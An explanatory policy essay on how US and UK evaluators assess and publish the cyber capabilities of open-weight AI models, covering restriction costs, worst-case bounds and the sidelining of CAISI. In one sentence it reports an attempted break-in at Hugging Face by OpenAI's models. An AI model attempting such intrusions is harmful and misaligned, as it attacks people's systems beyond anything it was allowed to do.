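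Small American companies are among those who would pay more if Chinese models were restricted. Straight Arrow News reported that Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, while comparable American ones cost roughly $4. At those prices, a start-up that uses 10 billion tokens a month would pay $1,800 for the Chinese models or about $40,000 for the American ones. Lindy, an AI start-up, expected to save millions of dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. On 22 July, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that restrictions would "function as a tax on intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

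These groups have money at stake, as do OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and would gain from restrictions on cheaper rivals. The price comparison exaggerates the typical saving because it uses the cheapest Chinese price and an ordinary American one. AISI found a much smaller difference for a long attack, where GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as Opus 4.6.

Restrictions would also remove benefits unrelated to price. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately, with no data going back to the provider, and can adapt them to particular jobs. A hospital that builds a tool on one doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model. A ban meant to protect defenders could take away one of their tools. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models in July to fight off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models.

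Such restrictions do not stem from capability estimates alone. Officials also complained about distillation and Nvidia chips, and a lower rating for K3 would not have resolved those complaints. A high rating can even help open models. Thorbecke argued that the alarm over K3 had forced Silicon Valley to admit that open models are a strategic asset.

Ratings that are too high also misdirect evaluators. CAISI has about $15m this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If its staff spend weeks on a model that turns out to be ordinary, they have less time for a developer nobody has examined.

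### Publishing a bound beside the best estimate

Unlike many errors, the release of weights can't be undone, so there is a case for giving readers the worst plausible result as well as the most likely one. For capability, the worst plausible result is the upper bound, which corresponds to the shortest plausible lag. Whether readers should act on it depends on the consequences for them of overestimating or underestimating capability.

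The hospital group could pay contractors $400,000 to do every stage of its plan in half the time. Suppose the 480 computer-months of exposure would cost it $4m on average, in ransom payments, repairs and cancelled operations. If the chance of a four-month lag is *p*, and the alternative is eight months, hiring the contractors is worthwhile when

*p* × $4m > $400,000, or *p* > 10%

The hospital would do nothing if the estimate were "about eight months." Adding "with a 20% chance of four" would lead it to hire the contractors, even though the best estimate is unchanged, because they would prevent an expected loss of $800,000.

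A government considering a ban on a whole class of models may face different costs. If a ban would cost businesses $300m and prevent $400m of damage when the lag is four months, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a four-month lag is above 75%. A 20% chance would therefore not justify the ban, even though it justifies contractors for the hospital.

Evaluators therefore shouldn't build caution into the best estimate, because they don't know whose decision they are informing. They should publish the bound beside it when being late would harm some readers far more than being early and the range is wide enough to change a plan. If the lag were known to be between 15 and 17 weeks, a separate bound would add little. The range for a real model is probably wider, since AISI's own two figures for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months.

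The main objection is that routine pessimism makes estimates useless. Suppose an evaluator finds a lag of six months and cuts it by a third to be safe, a ministry cuts the result by another third, and a hospital does the same. Six months becomes four, then about 2.7, then 1.8, and the hospital's staff can't tell how much of the urgency came from evidence. Defenders who rush to meet several deadlines that pass without incident will also start to ignore the warnings.

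That is a strong objection to shading a single number, but a weaker one to publishing a bound with a stated probability, because outsiders can test whether the bound is well calibrated. If better measurements never find a lag shorter than the bound, the evaluator is too pessimistic and should change its method. Readers who need the unaltered best estimate still have it.

### From the June order to the November draft

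CAISI has had trouble publishing any estimate. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer linked the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order directing security agencies to build a classified test of cyber ability.

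A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented the order. The report, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models internally, and that some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control over evaluation. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was "working closely together".

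Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the National Security Agency's part in testing but wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

CAISI then published a report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July and another, with UK AISI, on Kimi K3 on 23 July. Officials may have relaxed the order or made exceptions to it, but no public explanation has appeared. Both reports were about Chinese models, so they suited an administration that wanted evidence of an American lead. On 20 July, Fall confirmed his resignation after three months as director. The Commerce Department said it could name a permanent successor within weeks, according to Straight Arrow News.

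It had not done so by 13 August, when Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked why the White House had reportedly forced out both directors and blocked CAISI's reports. Elsewhere in it, he called Fall's departure a resignation, so it remains unclear why Fall left.

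Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration had instructed it in the AI Action Plan to study them and publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint, with sections on capabilities, security and safeguards but none on censorship. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, it listed censorship among the main risks. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September.

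On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some of its work has reached the public, though, such as the chemistry benchmark it developed with Scale AI, which FedScoop reported on in October.

On 24 November, CAISSI asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) lists 22 February as the deadline for comments. The draft appears to be the center's most recent publication as of early December. Guidance on how to test is useful to other evaluators, but a hospital can't use it to learn how capable the latest open-weight model is. CAISSI seems to have published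 no assessment of a named model since it updated the K3 report on 12 August.

### Which results should stay secret

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that identifies the open-weight model best at hacking, and states that it never refused to develop exploits, is useful to criminals as well as defenders. Publishing a test built on undisclosed software flaws would reveal those flaws, and a test stops working if its tasks leak into training data. NIST says that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across government may take part. Some of those developers hand over unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and they might stop if they expected the weaknesses to be made public.

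Most of these reasons are weaker when the model is open-weight. The developer has already released the model to everyone, so there is no confidential access to protect. Criminals can test it themselves or read the results that private companies such as Irregular publish. If the government withholds its estimate, hospitals and small businesses that can't run their own tests or see classified results are the most likely to go without one.

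Budd similarly argued that businesses can use CAISI's findings to avoid insecure models and that researchers can build on its methods. Publication also exposes mistakes. Outsiders could compare V4-Pro's scores with GPT-5's only because CAISI had published both, and the comparison raised doubt about its eight-month estimate. An error in a classified report could last much longer because fewer people could notice it.

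An evaluator can publish the estimate, its range and the test settings while withholding working exploits, private tasks and the prompts that produced the most dangerous results. The GLM-5.2 report does roughly this. If a result is alarming, the evaluator could warn the operators of power stations and hospitals first and publish a few weeks later, but with a lag of four months, even a short delay leaves everyone else noticeably less time to prepare.

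### Who can stop a report

Critics of CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please technology companies, according to the Associated Press. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center attention and money.

Fall's office has certainly lacked influence, which independence alone does not guarantee an evaluator. Transformer reported that the office seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the administration cut off foreign access to them in June, but that the results had little effect on the decision. Cabinet members, advisers and business leaders made the decision among themselves.

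An evaluator can be close to those in power and still publish, as the British institute, AISI, has done. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. AISI published its comparison of open and closed models in July, but it too decides what to release, and it kept its 2025 cyber results private until then.

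Congress has considered giving CAISI a firmer legal basis. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write its duties into law and raise its funding to $20m, while a larger draft bill would authorize $100m. Either bill would make the center harder to sideline. But money alone wouldn't stop an official from blocking a report, so a law meant to protect the findings would also have to specify who decides whether to publish them. It could, for example, require the center to release a summary within 30 days of finishing a test and to state in general terms what it left out.

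Joint testing offers some protection without a new law. Two governments worked on the K3 evaluation and put their names to the report. Either one would have had to persuade the other before withholding an unwelcome result or changing a number, unless their agreement gives either side a veto. AISI and CAISSI could extend this arrangement to the next leading open-weight model and agree on a publication date before either knows the result.
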